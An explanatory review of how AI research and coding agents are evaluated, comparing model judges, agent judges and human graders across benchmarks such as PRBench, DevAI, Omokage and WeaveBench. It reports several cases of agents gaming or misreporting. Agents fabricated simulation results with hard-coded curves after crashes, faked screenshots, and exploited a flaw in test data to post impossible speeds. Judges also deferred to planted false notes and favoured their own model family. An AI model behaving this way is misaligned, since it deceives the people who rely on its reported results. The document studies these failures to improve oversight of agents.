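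All the agents described the method far better than they carried it out. For example, in a task on ultrashort laser pulses, the agent left out a reordering step before a Fourier transform. This shifted the pulse by 500 femtoseconds, so the part of the curve that the task asked for was almost zero. In a condensed-matter task, a missing factor of $i$, the square root of minus one, made an entire table of results invalid. Neither mistake would be obvious to someone who read only the agent's summary. Comparing the results with a simple known case might have caught either one, but the team saw hardly any such checks in the logs.

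Other agents solved an easier problem than the one in the paper. For example, one nuclear-physics task required a model in which the particles and the field that holds them together determine each other, but the agent kept the field fixed. Its total energies and sizes for the nuclei were roughly right, but its single-particle energies were off by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, far outside the tolerance of half a million. A grader that checked only the total energies and sizes would have scored this work highly.

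The averages alone do not imply a success rate of zero, since an average data score of 21 could also arise if 23 per cent of runs scored just above 90 and the rest scored nothing. Still, 30 tasks are a small sample. An agent that could completely reproduce 9.5 per cent of similar papers would have a one-in-twenty chance of failing all 30.

The LessWrong post *ai is bad at physics* took the results seriously but pointed out that GPT-5.3 wasn't the strongest model available and criticised the prompt in the example task as rather bare. It asked for a new test with better models and several agents working together.

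No newer PRBench scores seem to be public, but later benchmarks suggest that the zero is out of date. In October 2026, Wu and colleagues tested ten agents on 93 reproduction tasks from fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. GPT-6 Astra scored above 90 per cent on 13 tasks and averaged 59 per cent across all of them. The tasks differ from PRBench's, and the 90 per cent threshold is easier to pass because it applies to the total score instead of to each part. Even so, there were 71 tasks that no agent passed, and the agents again did worst at the last stage, where the data have to support the paper's claim.

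*TheoPhysEval* (Raju, 2026) tested agents on shorter problems, 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, and the same model, GPT-6 Astra, got 98 per cent of the final answers right. A reproduction is harder partly because it requires many correct results. If an agent has a 98 per cent chance of getting each of ten independent results right, it will get all ten right only 82 per cent of the time.

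### A simulation that never ran

PRBench's most instructive failure comes from a task on the density matrix renormalisation group (DMRG), a method for calculating the behaviour of a chain of interacting quantum particles. An exact description of $n$ two-state particles requires $2^n$ numbers, which is about a million for 20 particles and more than $10^{30}$ for 100. DMRG makes the problem manageable by keeping only the most important states. It builds up the chain in a warm-up phase, then sweeps back and forth along it, improving the choice of states with each pass.

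The agent submitted a program that seemed to contain all of these stages. But the part that should have done the sweeps only repeated the warm-up. The scripts that wrote the results did not use the simulation and instead calculated smooth decay curves from constants in the code. The numbers in several figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

A check of the file format would have accepted this work, because the files had the right structure and contained numbers. Comparing the numbers with the reference data shows that they are wrong, but the grader has to read the code to find out why. If a plotting script contains a line such as `bond = 0.45 * np.exp(-x / 8.0)` and never loads any output from the simulation, the curve can't have come from the simulation. The grader has to trace where the constants come from, because fitting a decay curve to data that the program has calculated is a normal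 part of physics.

The different checks react as follows to three kinds of faulty work:

| Check | Invented decay curve | Correct values copied from the paper | Real simulation with a sign error |
|---|---|---|---|
| File format | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Comparison with reference data | Fails | Passes if the copy is precise enough | Fails |
| Running the code again | Gives the same curve | Gives the same values | Gives the same wrong result |
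| Reading the code | Can reveal the invented constants | Can reveal the copied values | May reveal the error |

In the DMRG task, comparing the agent's results with the reference data was enough to deny it most of its points. The grader must read the code for cases in the middle column, where the numbers are right but the agent has reproduced nothing. *Collider-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to repeat analyses from the Large Hadron Collider, has this problem because its reference values are public, so it combines a numerical score with a model judge that examines where the agent's values came from.

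Wu and colleagues take a different precaution. They delete all of an agent's output, run its code again in a fresh container without internet access and grade only what this second run produces. This exposes files that the agent copied or saved from elsewhere, but a script with a hard-coded decay curve would draw the same curve again. They therefore require intermediate evidence in their rubrics, such as the raw output and a record that the calculation converged. An agent could invent this evidence too, though that would take more work and leave more for a grader to find.

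A fabricated submission's total can depend heavily on its code score. In an invented example, the submission receives 90 for its description of the method, 10 for code, 2 for data and 100 for completeness, for a total of 13.7. If the grader sees the functions for warm-up and sweeps, assumes that they work and gives the code 80 instead, the total rises to 34.7, slightly above the best agent's average.

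Qiu and colleagues found fabricated data in several tasks, usually after a simulation had crashed, failed to converge or run too slowly, even though the instructions forbade hard-coded results. They suggest that agents lose sight of such instructions during long runs. The agents may instead have remembered the rule but given priority to delivering every file, and the paper has no experiment that could distinguish between the two explanations. It also gives no estimate of how many fabrications the grader missed, so the reported cases are a minimum.

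### How far anyone has checked the grades

PRBench's developers call their evaluation "rigorous" and "reliable". Physicists wrote the rubrics and the reference solutions, but a model applies the rubrics. For example, a rubric may require the program to sweep back and forth along the chain, but the model still has to recognise that a function with the right name only repeats the warm-up. The paper does not compare the model's grades with physicists' grades for the same work.

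It doesn't name the grading model either, so readers can't tell whether the grader belongs to the same family as one of the tested models. That could give the tested model an advantage, as in the PETSc benchmark. You, Ke and colleagues observed this with an agent judge when they had GPT-5.6 Sol grade their physics runs and then repeated some of the grading with Claude Opus 5.5. The two made the same pass-or-fail decision on almost all of GPT-6 Astra's work, but Claude was more lenient with the work of other Claude models.

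The paper also gives no data on repeatability. Each agent took every task three times, which reduces the effect of luck on its average. This was sensible, since *PaperBench* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark on reproducing AI research, found large differences between runs on the same paper. But measuring the grader's own variation would require grading the same saved files repeatedly.

OpenAI's *PaperBench* gives an idea of what such checks might find. It compared its model judge with human graders and reported an F1 score of 0.83. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that were correct with the share of deserved passes that it gave. If both were 0.83, about one in six of the judge's passes would be wrong, and it would miss about one in six deserved passes. That judge used a 2025 model, and newer ones may well do better.

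FrontierPhysics reports that its physicists reviewed all 168 of GPT-6 Astra's runs at one effort setting and found nine that had been wrongly marked as failures. Nine errors in 168 is a good record for research this complex, but correcting them raised the number of passes from 25 to 34, more than a third, because so few runs had passed. PRBench's success rate of zero is at least as sensitive, since correcting a single wrongly failed task would raise it to 3.3 per cent.

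The reference solutions can be wrong too. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review six benchmarks on which leading models seemed to do badly. One was PHYBench, an earlier benchmark with the same first author as PRBench. Its grading script gave no credit for the answer $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the reference was written in the equivalent form $\sqrt{6}P/18$. On a set of 100 PHYBench questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 26.5 to 90.2 per cent after the reviewers removed 13 questions and replaced the grader. In another, expert-written benchmark, 29 of the 50 questions needed repairs.

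PRBench is better protected against both problems. A model can match equivalent results given in different units, and the reference data come from programs that one expert has run and another has checked. But its tasks are far more complicated than questions answered by a single formula, which leaves more places for a mistake. Ansari and colleagues did not review PRBench, so their error rates can't be applied to it.

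The simplest missing check is to have the model grade the experts' own solutions. You, Ke and colleagues did something similar for 33 of their tasks. They graded published papers or manuscripts by the physicists who had written the tasks, and these scored 96.2 per cent on average. For PRBench, this check would show whether success is possible at all. If the grader gives an expert's code 85 points because the rubric is too strict, no agent can pass that task under the 0.9 rule, and the success rate of zero partly reflects the grader.

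A second check would cover the agents' work. The framework already saves the files from each run, so the research groups could take one submission for each of the 30 tasks, grade it without seeing the model's score and then compare the two scores. To test whether the grader detects fabrication, they could add a submission that contains the experts' correct data and a script that only prints them. A numerical comparison would give that submission full marks for data, so the grader could catch the fabrication only by reading the code.

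## DevAI: agent graders compared with human graders

PRBench's developers never compared their grader with physicists, but an earlier study from Meta and the Saudi university KAUST compared an agent grader with human graders on programming tasks. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, presented at the ICML conference in 2025, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues had people, a model judge and an agent judge grade the same work. The agent judge matched the people's final verdicts in 84 to 92 per cent of cases, depending on which agent had done the work, and the model judge matched them in 60 to 84 per cent.

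### The tasks and the agents that attempted them

The study's benchmark, DevAI, has 55 small AI-development tasks with 365 requirements in total. One task is to write a program that recognises emotions in recorded speech. Its seven requirements include loading a particular dataset, building a certain type of neural network in `src/model.py`, saving the accuracy to a text file and letting users upload their own recordings. Each requirement is either met or not, and some depend on others. The accuracy file, for instance, depends on the sound processing and the network.

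Three open-source coding agents, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, had thirty minutes for each task. All three used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In their final verdicts, the human graders found that MetaGPT met 22 per cent of the requirements, GPT-Pilot 45 per cent and OpenHands 43 per cent. GPT-Pilot and OpenHands each completed one whole task, and MetaGPT completed none.

### How three people reached a verdict

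Three of the paper's authors, each with more than five years' experience in AI, graded the work of all three agents. They first worked separately with few instructions, because the team wanted to see how much ordinary graders differ. Each pair disagreed on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of the requirements.

The graders described using different methods, which explains some of this. One passed code if it ran and met the requirement, and worked out how to start it if the agent had left no instructions. Another judged the code by reading it, without running it.

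The three then discussed their disagreements, showing one another the evidence, until they agreed on a verdict for every requirement. The team trusted the verdicts that all three had agreed on from the start. The full set of consensus verdicts became the standard for the automatic graders.

### How the agent judge compared

The agent judge checks one requirement at a time. It maps the project's files, finds the ones the requirement refers to, reads them and asks GPT-4o whether they meet the requirement. If it has a log of the tested agent's work, it also retrieves the steps in which the tested agent ran or saved those files, with any error messages. None of the judge's modules runs the program, so its only direct evidence of a crash is the log. The model judge has no modules for finding the relevant files.

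The team tested both judges with and without the logs, which it had to collect with its own code. This table gives the percentage of requirements on which each grader agreed with the consensus:

| Grader | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge, without logs | 84.2 | 65.3 | 60.4 |
| Model judge, with logs | 68.9 | 71.9 | 70.8 |
| Agent judge, without logs | 88.5 | 83.9 | 90.4 |
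| Agent judge, with logs | 92.1 | 86.6 | 90.2 |
| One person (average of three) | 89.3 | 84.9 | 85.7 |
| Majority vote of three people | 95.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 |

With logs, the agent judge agreed with the consensus more often than the average human grader did for all three agents, but without logs it did so only for OpenHands. The comparison somewhat favours the human graders, because each of them helped to form the consensus. A majority vote of the three human graders still did better than either automatic grader.

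### Reading agreement against the base rate

If an agent fails 80 of 100 requirements, a grader that always answers "fail" agrees with a perfect reference on 80 per cent of them but misses all 20 successes.

MetaGPT failed 78 per cent of its requirements, which is close to this example. A grader that always answered "fail" would have agreed with the consensus 78 per cent of the time, more often than the model judge with logs (69 per cent). For OpenHands, the same grader would have agreed 57 per cent of the time. The model judge without logs did only slightly better, at 60 per cent, mostly because it was far too strict. It passed 11 per cent of the requirements, while the human graders passed 43 per cent.

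Cohen's kappa takes these base rates into account. For OpenHands, the people passed 42.9 per cent of the requirements and the agent judge without logs passed 42.6 per cent. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would still agree about half the time:

$$p_e = 0.429 \times 0.426 + 0.571 \times 0.574 \approx 0.51, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.904 - 0.51}{1 - 0.51} \approx 0.80.$$

The same calculation gives the model judge a kappa of 0.11. Its 60 per cent agreement was barely better than chance.

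The agent judge and the people had similar pass rates but disagreed on 9.6 per cent of the requirements, or about 35. The judge failed 18 that the people had passed and passed 17 that they had failed, so the errors almost cancelled out in the total. They hardly matter for OpenHands' overall score, but they would mislead a developer who used the verdicts to decide what to fix. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey of agent judges, mistakenly reports that the judge's decisions differed from the human verdict only 0.3 per cent of the time, which is the gap between the two pass rates.

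Kappa becomes unstable when one of the labels is very rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which compares model judges with people on rule violations by coding agents, found kappas around zero despite high agreement. If 100 runs include two violations, a judge that misses both and flags one harmless run agrees with the people on 97 runs, but its kappa is slightly below zero. If the judge caught both violations and still raised the false alarm, its kappa would be about 0.8. A tester therefore needs a sample with many more than two violations before drawing conclusions from kappa.

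### Which of the judge's abilities mattered

Zhuge and colleagues tested what the agent judge needed by adding its modules one at a time and grading OpenHands' work after each addition. When the judge could only put the question to GPT-4o, its agreement with the human graders was 65 per cent. Adding the map of the project raised agreement to 76 per cent, adding the ability to read files raised it to 82, and adding the ability to locate the relevant files raised it to 90. These gains depend partly on the order, since locating a file is of little use to a judge that can't read it.

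Retrieving steps from the log made almost no difference for OpenHands, but it raised agreement for GPT-Pilot from 83.9 to 86.6 per cent. Three other modules did harm or failed to help:

- A search for relevant code snippets lowered agreement from 90 to 86 per cent. The projects were small enough for the judge to do without it.
- A planning module, which let the judge choose its next action, made the evidence less consistent.
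- A memory of earlier verdicts may have made the judge too willing to pass a requirement when it had already passed a related one.

The team left all three out. The resulting judge follows a largely fixed procedure and has little freedom to decide how to investigate.

The team chose these modules partly by how well they worked on OpenHands' projects, so the 90 per cent figure for OpenHands may be slightly too high. The results for MetaGPT and GPT-Pilot are a fairer test, and they are also good.

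Half of the judge's remaining errors on OpenHands' work involved datasets or data processing. In others, the judge read a requirement too loosely. One task required the agent to tune settings such as the learning rate, which controls how quickly a model changes during training. The judge passed the code because it set these values, but the human graders failed it because it never tuned them. A better model might catch more such cases. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another model from 2024, raised agreement from 90 to 93 per cent.

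### What the human consensus is worth

The final consensus differed from the graders' original majority vote on 5 to 6 per cent of the requirements, or about 60 verdicts. In these cases one grader had persuaded the other two. This suggests that the discussion brought out evidence the other two had missed, although a confident grader can also persuade colleagues to accept a wrong verdict. The discussion could not correct mistakes that all three graders had made independently.

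Errors in the consensus limit how precisely anyone can measure a judge's accuracy. If the consensus is wrong on a share $e$ of the requirements and a judge agrees with it on a share $A$, the judge's true accuracy lies between $A - e$ and $A + e$. With $e = 5$ per cent, the agent judge's 90 per cent agreement on OpenHands means its true accuracy could be anywhere from 85 to 95 per cent. The study is good evidence that the agent judge is about as accurate as one person, but it is too imprecise to show that the judge is better.

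Zhuge and colleagues also paid ten master's and doctoral students with no direct connection to the study to grade seven of OpenHands' projects. The students' majority vote matched the original graders' consensus on 40 of 42 requirements. This is reassuring because the original graders were also authors of the paper. But the sample is small, and the students could have made some of the same mistakes as the original graders.

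Disagreement between people also limits how well any judge can do when there is no consensus. For *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on designing software specifications, two reviewers labelled the same 852 items and agreed on 763, or 89.6 per cent. On each of the other 89, any verdict has to match one reviewer and contradict the other. The highest possible average agreement with the two is therefore

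$$\frac{763 + 89/2}{852} \approx 94.8 \text{ per cent}.$$

A single model judge reached 89.9 per cent. It was five points below the best possible result, not ten.

### What the grading cost

The three human graders spent a combined 58 hours grading separately and 28.5 hours in discussion. The paper values this time at $15 an hour, or $1,297.50 in total. The agent judge took about two hours and cost $30.58 in model calls, 2.4 per cent of the cost of the human grading.

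Fifteen dollars an hour is very low pay for experienced AI researchers, so the real saving could be larger. But the comparison is between one automatic grader and three people who also had a long discussion. One person working alone took about 19 hours, or about $290 at that rate. The agent judge cost about a tenth as much and did roughly as well.

The model judge finished in 11 minutes but cost $29.63, almost as much as the agent judge, because no earlier step selected the relevant text for it to read. The agent judge cost about a dollar more and took less than two hours longer, and it was much more accurate. A team with a new benchmark should still budget for human grading of a sample to check whether its judge works there.

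### An agent judge for longer research runs

DevAI's projects were short. OpenHands took six minutes per task on average and left about 97 lines of code, so a judge could usually have read all of it at once. A judge that works well on such projects may miss important evidence in a run that lasts for hours.

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, tested an agent judge on much longer work. Their benchmark, AutoResearchEval, has 100 tasks based on published science. In each, an agent goes from a hypothesis to a finished report without human help. Eight agents attempted every task, producing 800 runs that averaged 92 steps. The judge had to identify which of 45 kinds of failure had occurred in each run, such as invented citations or conclusions that the results don't support.

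Three experts independently labelled 50 of the runs to provide a standard. They revised the definitions and repeated the labelling until their agreement reached a kappa of 0.85 in the fifth round.

The judge was Claude Opus 5, running in the coding tool Claude Code. For each run, it received the report, code, data and logs, and it could repeat calculations that needed little computing power. It had to support every problem with evidence such as a file name, a line in the log or an exact number. A script rejected analyses that were too short or had too little evidence, and the judge then tried again. In a separate step, a model matched each problem to one of the 45 kinds of failure.

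Opus 5 also graded the runs as an ordinary model judge, with a single call and only the transcript. The table compares both sets of grades with the experts' grades. Precision is the share of a judge's reported failures that the experts also found, and recall is the share of the experts' failures that the judge found.

| Judge and level of detail | Agreement (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Kappa |
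|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge, 45 kinds of failure | 84.6 | 70.2 | 63.5 | 0.53 |
| Agent judge, 45 kinds of failure | 92.1 | 85.4 | 80.7 | 0.75 |
| Model judge, four broad causes | 89.3 | 78.8 | 72.1 | 0.62 |
| Agent judge, four broad causes | 95.3 | 91.0 | 87.2 | 0.83 |

The agent judge's advantage therefore persists on longer work. Both judges used the same model, so the gain must come from the extra evidence, the more detailed procedure or both. The evidence clearly matters in some cases. In one, an agent reported that removing half the connections in a neural network had cut its energy use to about 596 picojoules, but the agent's results file gave 1,191.4, the same as for the full network. A grader that read only the report would have no reason to doubt the lower figure.

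The agent judge's kappa of 0.75 is below the experts' 0.85, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable. The experts had spent five rounds agreeing on definitions, and the judge was then tested on the same 50 runs. Cohen's kappa also measures agreement between two graders, and there were three experts. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that researchers often use kappa for evaluations it doesn't fit, including those with agent judges, because such judges consist of several interacting parts. The objection to agent judges seems too strong, because if a judge keeps the same settings and grades every item against one consensus, as in the DevAI study, we can reasonably treat it as a single grader.

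A more serious concern is that the procedure may encourage the judge to find too many failures. The judge is told to find 25 to 40 problems in most runs, and after a rejection it must list at least five more than before. Its precision of 85 per cent on the 50 test runs suggests that this did little harm there. But if the published figures pool all 45 kinds of failure, the judge reported about ten kinds per test run, compared with almost 16 per run across all 800 runs. Unless the test runs were unusually good, the judge reported failures more readily in the full set, and its precision there could be lower.

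Fei and colleagues acknowledge that they report agreement only as an overall figure. They are less confident in labels that require judging the agent's reasoning than in labels that can be checked against a file.

### Other comparisons from 2026

Agent judges have also come close to human graders on recent coding work, but the results depend on how finely they have to grade. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) took real requests from users of coding agents and scored the resulting software from 0 to 2 on 11 criteria. Two people graded each piece of work, and a third reviewed their reasons and set the reference score. The judge didn't match the reference scores closely enough when it used the rubric written for people, so the team rewrote the judge's instructions over several rounds.

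The revised judge agreed with the reference on 93.0 per cent of decisions about whether work was usable (a score above 0), and people did so on 92.9 per cent. But the tested agents earned 77 to 92 per cent of the available points on their first attempts, so scores of 0 were probably uncommon, and a grader that called everything usable might also have done well. On exact scores, the judge matched human performance only for some criteria, and Shi and colleagues say its agreement with people still needs to improve.

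The newest and largest models may not be necessary for this kind of grading. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), people labelled rubric items independently and then resolved their disagreements. An agent judge using DeepSeek V4 Flash matched 96.9 per cent of the resulting labels, compared with 97.3 per cent for a judge using Claude Opus 5 and 95.5 per cent for one using GPT-5.6 Sol.

For short tasks, a plain model judge may be enough. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave such a judge grading notes for small goals within a conversation, such as a single step in an airline customer-service task. The judge's kappa with a human grader was 0.84 to 0.92, higher than the agent judge's in either the DevAI or the AutoResearch study. But one of the validation exercises covered only 73 goals, and the researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement, which raises the score.

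## Omokage and WeaveBench: checking agents that grade from full work records

A finished file often doesn't show how an agent produced it. If a task asks for a screenshot of a monitoring dashboard after a repair, an agent that can't open the dashboard could draw a convincing one with a few lines of Python, and a grader that sees only the image might accept it. The record of the agent's commands would contain the drawing code. Two evaluators from 2026, Omokage and WeaveBench, read the whole record for this reason, but their developers checked them in very different ways.

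### What Omokage's Investigator looks for

In *Omokage*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how coding agents make programs run fast on graphics processors (GPUs). The team, based mainly at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, gave 28 models the same 30 small numerical programs to convert from ordinary C to CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. In each of the resulting 840 sessions, the agent decided when to stop.

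A fixed script, the Verifier, checks every solution's output and speed. The Investigator, a coding agent that may not run any code, then reads the work record, the program and the Verifier's results. It answers eleven groups of questions, such as whether the tested agent cheated, how it handled errors and why it stopped. A stop counts as justified only if the tested agent correctly argued that the program could not be made faster and hadn't already spent a long time trying without success. Only 6 of the 840 stops met this standard, which the final programs could not have shown.

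Records can run to hundreds of steps, so ordinary code first groups the steps into phases and builds an index. The Investigator reads the summaries and opens the original steps when it needs them. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Antigravity don't release the model's reasoning, so the Investigator has to infer an agent's motives from the messages and actions in the record.

Most of these labels describe behaviour and don't affect whether a solution passes. A bug report can affect the result, but only after a separate agent, the Bug Verifier, has run the program and reproduced the fault. The Investigator made 77 bug reports, and the Bug Verifier reproduced 56. A person reviewed those 56 and failed 28 solutions. This check protects agents against invented bugs, but it can't catch bugs that the Investigator misses.

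The question about cheating arose from a task in an earlier round, which was to find the shortest routes between all points in a network. The test networks contained so many zero-length connections that every shortest route had length zero. Four models exploited this and reached 24 to 78 times the maximum speed the researchers had calculated. Their answers were correct, so checking only the output could not reveal the exploit. The researchers replaced the networks with measured internet delays and reran every model.

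### A second evaluator for 180 sessions

Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 809 of the sessions. Another Anthropic model, Fable 5.2, labelled Opus 5.5's own 30 sessions, and Opus 4.6 labelled one that Opus 5.5's safeguards had blocked. No model graded itself, but Anthropic's models graded one another, which could bias the labels in their favour. The team therefore had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol re-examine all 180 sessions from the six Claude models, using the same prepared records and instructions.

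The two evaluators gave the same answer in more than 85 per cent of sessions for 10 of the 17 labels. These seven show the range:

| Question | Same label | Most frequent difference (Claude's label first) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the solution legitimate? | 98% | Suspect, no finding (3 sessions) |
| Did the agent analyse performance with numbers? | 89% | Quantitative, qualitative (8) |
| Did it work by testing hypotheses? | 87% | Yes, mixed (17) |
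| Was it right about its program's correctness? | 81% | Yes, partly (30) |
| Why did it stop? | 75% | Went on without gain, no reason (25) |
| Does the final speed fit the bottleneck it named? | 52% | Yes, unknown (38) |
| Could it have caught the cause of a failure? | 44% | Yes, unknown (41) |

The 98 per cent agreement on legitimacy is less informative than it looks. In the three sessions on which the evaluators differed, Claude flagged a problem and GPT didn't. Agreement would also be 98 per cent if those were the only sessions Claude flagged and GPT had answered "no finding" in all 180, but kappa would then be zero. The published comparison can't rule this out because it doesn't show how many sessions both evaluators flagged.

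GPT also graded the Claude agents more harshly in several respects. When grading whether an agent had judged its own program correctly, it lowered 30 labels from "yes" to "partly" and raised only one from "partly" to "yes". Claude may favour its own family, or GPT may be stricter with everyone. Finding out which would require GPT to grade sessions from other companies' agents as well.

Some of the study's most striking findings depend on those sessions. According to the Claude evaluator, OpenAI's models never analysed performance quantitatively, and open-weight models ignored or missed 34 per cent of their performance errors, compared with 9 per cent for closed models. No second evaluator checked either finding. Both evaluators ranked the six Claude models in the same order by the share of performance errors each ignored, which is encouraging, although the GPT evaluator listed more errors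 overall.

### How "unknown" changes a reported rate

The first of the two labels with the lowest agreement concerns an agent's conclusion that memory speed limits its program. The evaluator answers "yes" if the program reaches at least half of the GPU's maximum memory speed. The evaluators differed in 87 sessions, but GPT had answered "unknown" in 67 of these, and they gave opposite answers in only 16. Without the unknowns, agreement could be as high as $93/(93+16)$, or 85 per cent.

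Under the instructions, the evaluator can answer "unknown" here only when it can't obtain the necessary numbers, and it should derive missing ones from the original program. GPT may just have attempted that calculation less often.

For the other label, GPT answered "unknown" in 74 of the 100 sessions where GPT and Claude differed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to GPT's tendency to avoid choosing between yes and no, which is only part of the explanation. In 40 of the 100 sessions, Claude answered "not applicable" and GPT answered "unknown" or "yes". The question is about the cause of a failure, and most solutions hadn't failed. The instructions offered only "yes", "no" and "unknown", so adding "not applicable" might have removed many of these differences.

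An invented example shows how much the treatment of "unknown" can matter. Two evaluators read the same 100 sessions. The first answers "yes" in 60 and "no" in 40. The second gives the same answers except in 20 sessions from each group, where it answers "unknown", leaving 40 "yes" and 20 "no".

| Treatment of "unknown" | Second evaluator's "yes" rate | Agreement with the first |
|---|---|---|
| Leave those sessions out | 67% | 100% |
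| Count it as "no" | 40% | 80% |
| Keep it as a third answer | 40%, with 40% unknown | 60% |

A report could therefore describe the same answers as perfect agreement or as agreement in three cases out of five. Leaving out the unknowns is reasonable only if those sessions resemble the rest. They may not, because an agent that leaves a thin record will probably produce more unknowns, and it would then be graded only on its best-documented work. Publishing all three counts is safest.

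Whether the second evaluator should have abstained in those 40 sessions depends on how accurate the first one was. If a person reads the sessions and finds 36 of the first evaluator's answers right, the second was too cautious, but if only 20 are right, the first was guessing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't show which evaluator was right.

### WeaveBench's single judge

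In *WeaveBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told their judge to give no credit for anything it can't verify. Their benchmark, from Microsoft Research Asia and Tsinghua University, has 114 tasks that require both desktop applications and the command line. In one, an agent plays a computer game to find a bug and then repairs the source code.

GPT-5.5 judges every entry. Each case starts in a fresh process, so nothing carries over from the previous one. The judge can open files, view images one at a time and review the agent's steps. It divides the requirements for each file into three to eight conditions, such as "the trace list contains at least 100 items", and must cite evidence for its decision on each.

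The judge also looks for nine kinds of cheating, including drawn screenshots and invented measurements. If it finds one, the whole task scores zero. To report cheating, the judge must be at least 85 per cent confident and quote the evidence from the record. The quotation is probably the better safeguard, since model judges often report high confidence in wrong grades.

Reading the record lowered pass rates substantially. A judge that saw only the final files passed GPT-5.5 on 53.5 per cent of tasks, while the full procedure passed it on 33.3 per cent. Pass rates for three other GPT models also fell by at least ten points. Li and colleagues treat the entire difference as inflation that the full procedure removed. Much of it probably is, because agents faked screenshots even though the instructions forbade it and let them submit a note explaining why one was missing. But some of the difference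 could come from false accusations, since each one makes an agent fail the whole task.

Only a human check could tell the two apart. According to the paper's appendix, a co-author spot-checked "every verdict" against the record, but the main text mentions only a sample. Neither states how many verdicts the co-author found to be wrong.

Using one judge throughout makes entries easier to compare, because a judge that is equally strict with every entry hardly changes the ranking. Omokage used more than one judge, and five of its six justified stops belonged to Opus 5.5, the only model whose sessions Fable 5.2 had labelled. Opus 5.5 may have been better at knowing when to stop, or Fable 5.2 may have been a more generous judge.

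However, a single judge can't reveal its own blind spots, and GPT-5.5 graded its own work as well as the other models'. Omokage used a second evaluator, which showed which labels depend heavily on who assigns them. A benchmark can get both advantages by having one judge score every entry and a second recheck a random sample of each tested model's entries.

### Reviewers who already know the verdict

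A person who checks a judge's verdict usually knows the verdict before opening the record, which can influence the result. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label quotations from community discussions by theme. Those who first saw a model's suggestions weren't any faster, but they felt more confident and their labels moved strongly towards the model's. Using these labels as the ground truth raised the model's measured performance.

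*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found a similar effect on questions with definite answers, though a suggestion may have more influence on how people interpret themes. On the examples the model got wrong, people who saw its judgement, evidence and reasoning did worse than people without help. WeaveBench's judge gives much the same information, a verdict with quoted evidence. Showing people two outputs with contrasting judgements seemed to reduce the problem, which is another reason to have a second judge.

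A simple remedy is to have annotators record their own answers before they see the model's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of how to label speakers' characteristics, used this order, and the model's answers still helped identify several examples that people had overlooked.

Agent judges need the same protection. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four of them tools, the full record and a false note saying that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40 per cent of verdicts that had been correct without it. In most of the cases where the note misled one of the two Claude judges, the judge had investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Notes attributed to an earlier AI judge also influenced verdicts, but less than those attributed to an expert.

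Knowing an earlier claim probably does less harm when the reviewer has to test it. Omokage's Bug Verifier starts from the Investigator's claims but must base every verdict on running the program, and it did not confirm 21 of the 77 claims.

### When both evaluators miss the same thing

Two evaluators that work separately can still agree on a wrong answer, since leading models share many of their errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) describe the worst case, in which the less accurate evaluator also makes every mistake the more accurate one makes, so comparing their verdicts reveals none of those shared mistakes.

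Choosing a judge from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors. But among the leading judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated across companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). Gorbett and colleagues found a lower correlation between models from different families, but pairing such models hardly changed how often both accepted a false claim. The rate fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent in one version of the test and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent in another.

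Omokage's two evaluators also used the same prepared records and instructions. Both could overlook a decisive step if the code that prepared the records put it under the wrong heading, and both would define cheating too narrowly if the instructions did.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a test that finds some shared errors without reference answers. The tester asks each evaluator separately about a claim and its opposite, for example "the agent timed its final version" and "the agent never timed its final version". An evaluator that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two evaluators that both do this share an error. The test misses mistakes that are consistent across the pair. In the paper's example, two models accept the same false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. In six of these they also accept the true claim, which exposes the error. In the other four they reject the true claim, so they appear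 to agree on the right answer.

To find the rest, someone has to read cases on which the evaluators agree. Reviewing only the three disputed legitimacy verdicts in Omokage would never uncover cheating that both evaluators had missed. A person could instead read a random 60 of the other 177 sessions without seeing either verdict. If 5 per cent of the agreed verdicts were wrong, the chance of finding no error in the sample would be at most about

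$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.046.$$

A clean sample would therefore be good evidence that the rate of shared errors is below 5 per cent, provided the reader can recognise cheating in GPU code.

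## HAL and Agents' Last Exam: evaluation run by fixed scripts

Second judges and human spot checks are necessary when a model does the grading, because its mistakes are hard to predict. Fixed scripts also make mistakes, but they repeat them every time, and anyone who can read the code may find them. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of professional computer work, gives three reasons for grading with code wherever possible. A model judge can change when its developer updates it, which could reorder a leaderboard even though no agent has changed. General questions, such as whether a result looks right, are too vague to separate a correct result from a nearly correct one. And anyone who has the saved files can rerun a script on them without paying for model calls.

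The case for code is even stronger in orchestration. Creating a container, keeping time and collecting files each have a correct procedure, which should be the same for every agent. If a model decided when to stop a run or offer a second attempt, some agents would get an easier test than others. Orchestration should include a model only if the task needs one, as with τ²-bench's simulated customer.

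### One harness for nine benchmarks

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), shows that ordinary code can run a large evaluation. The team, led from Princeton University, tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each.

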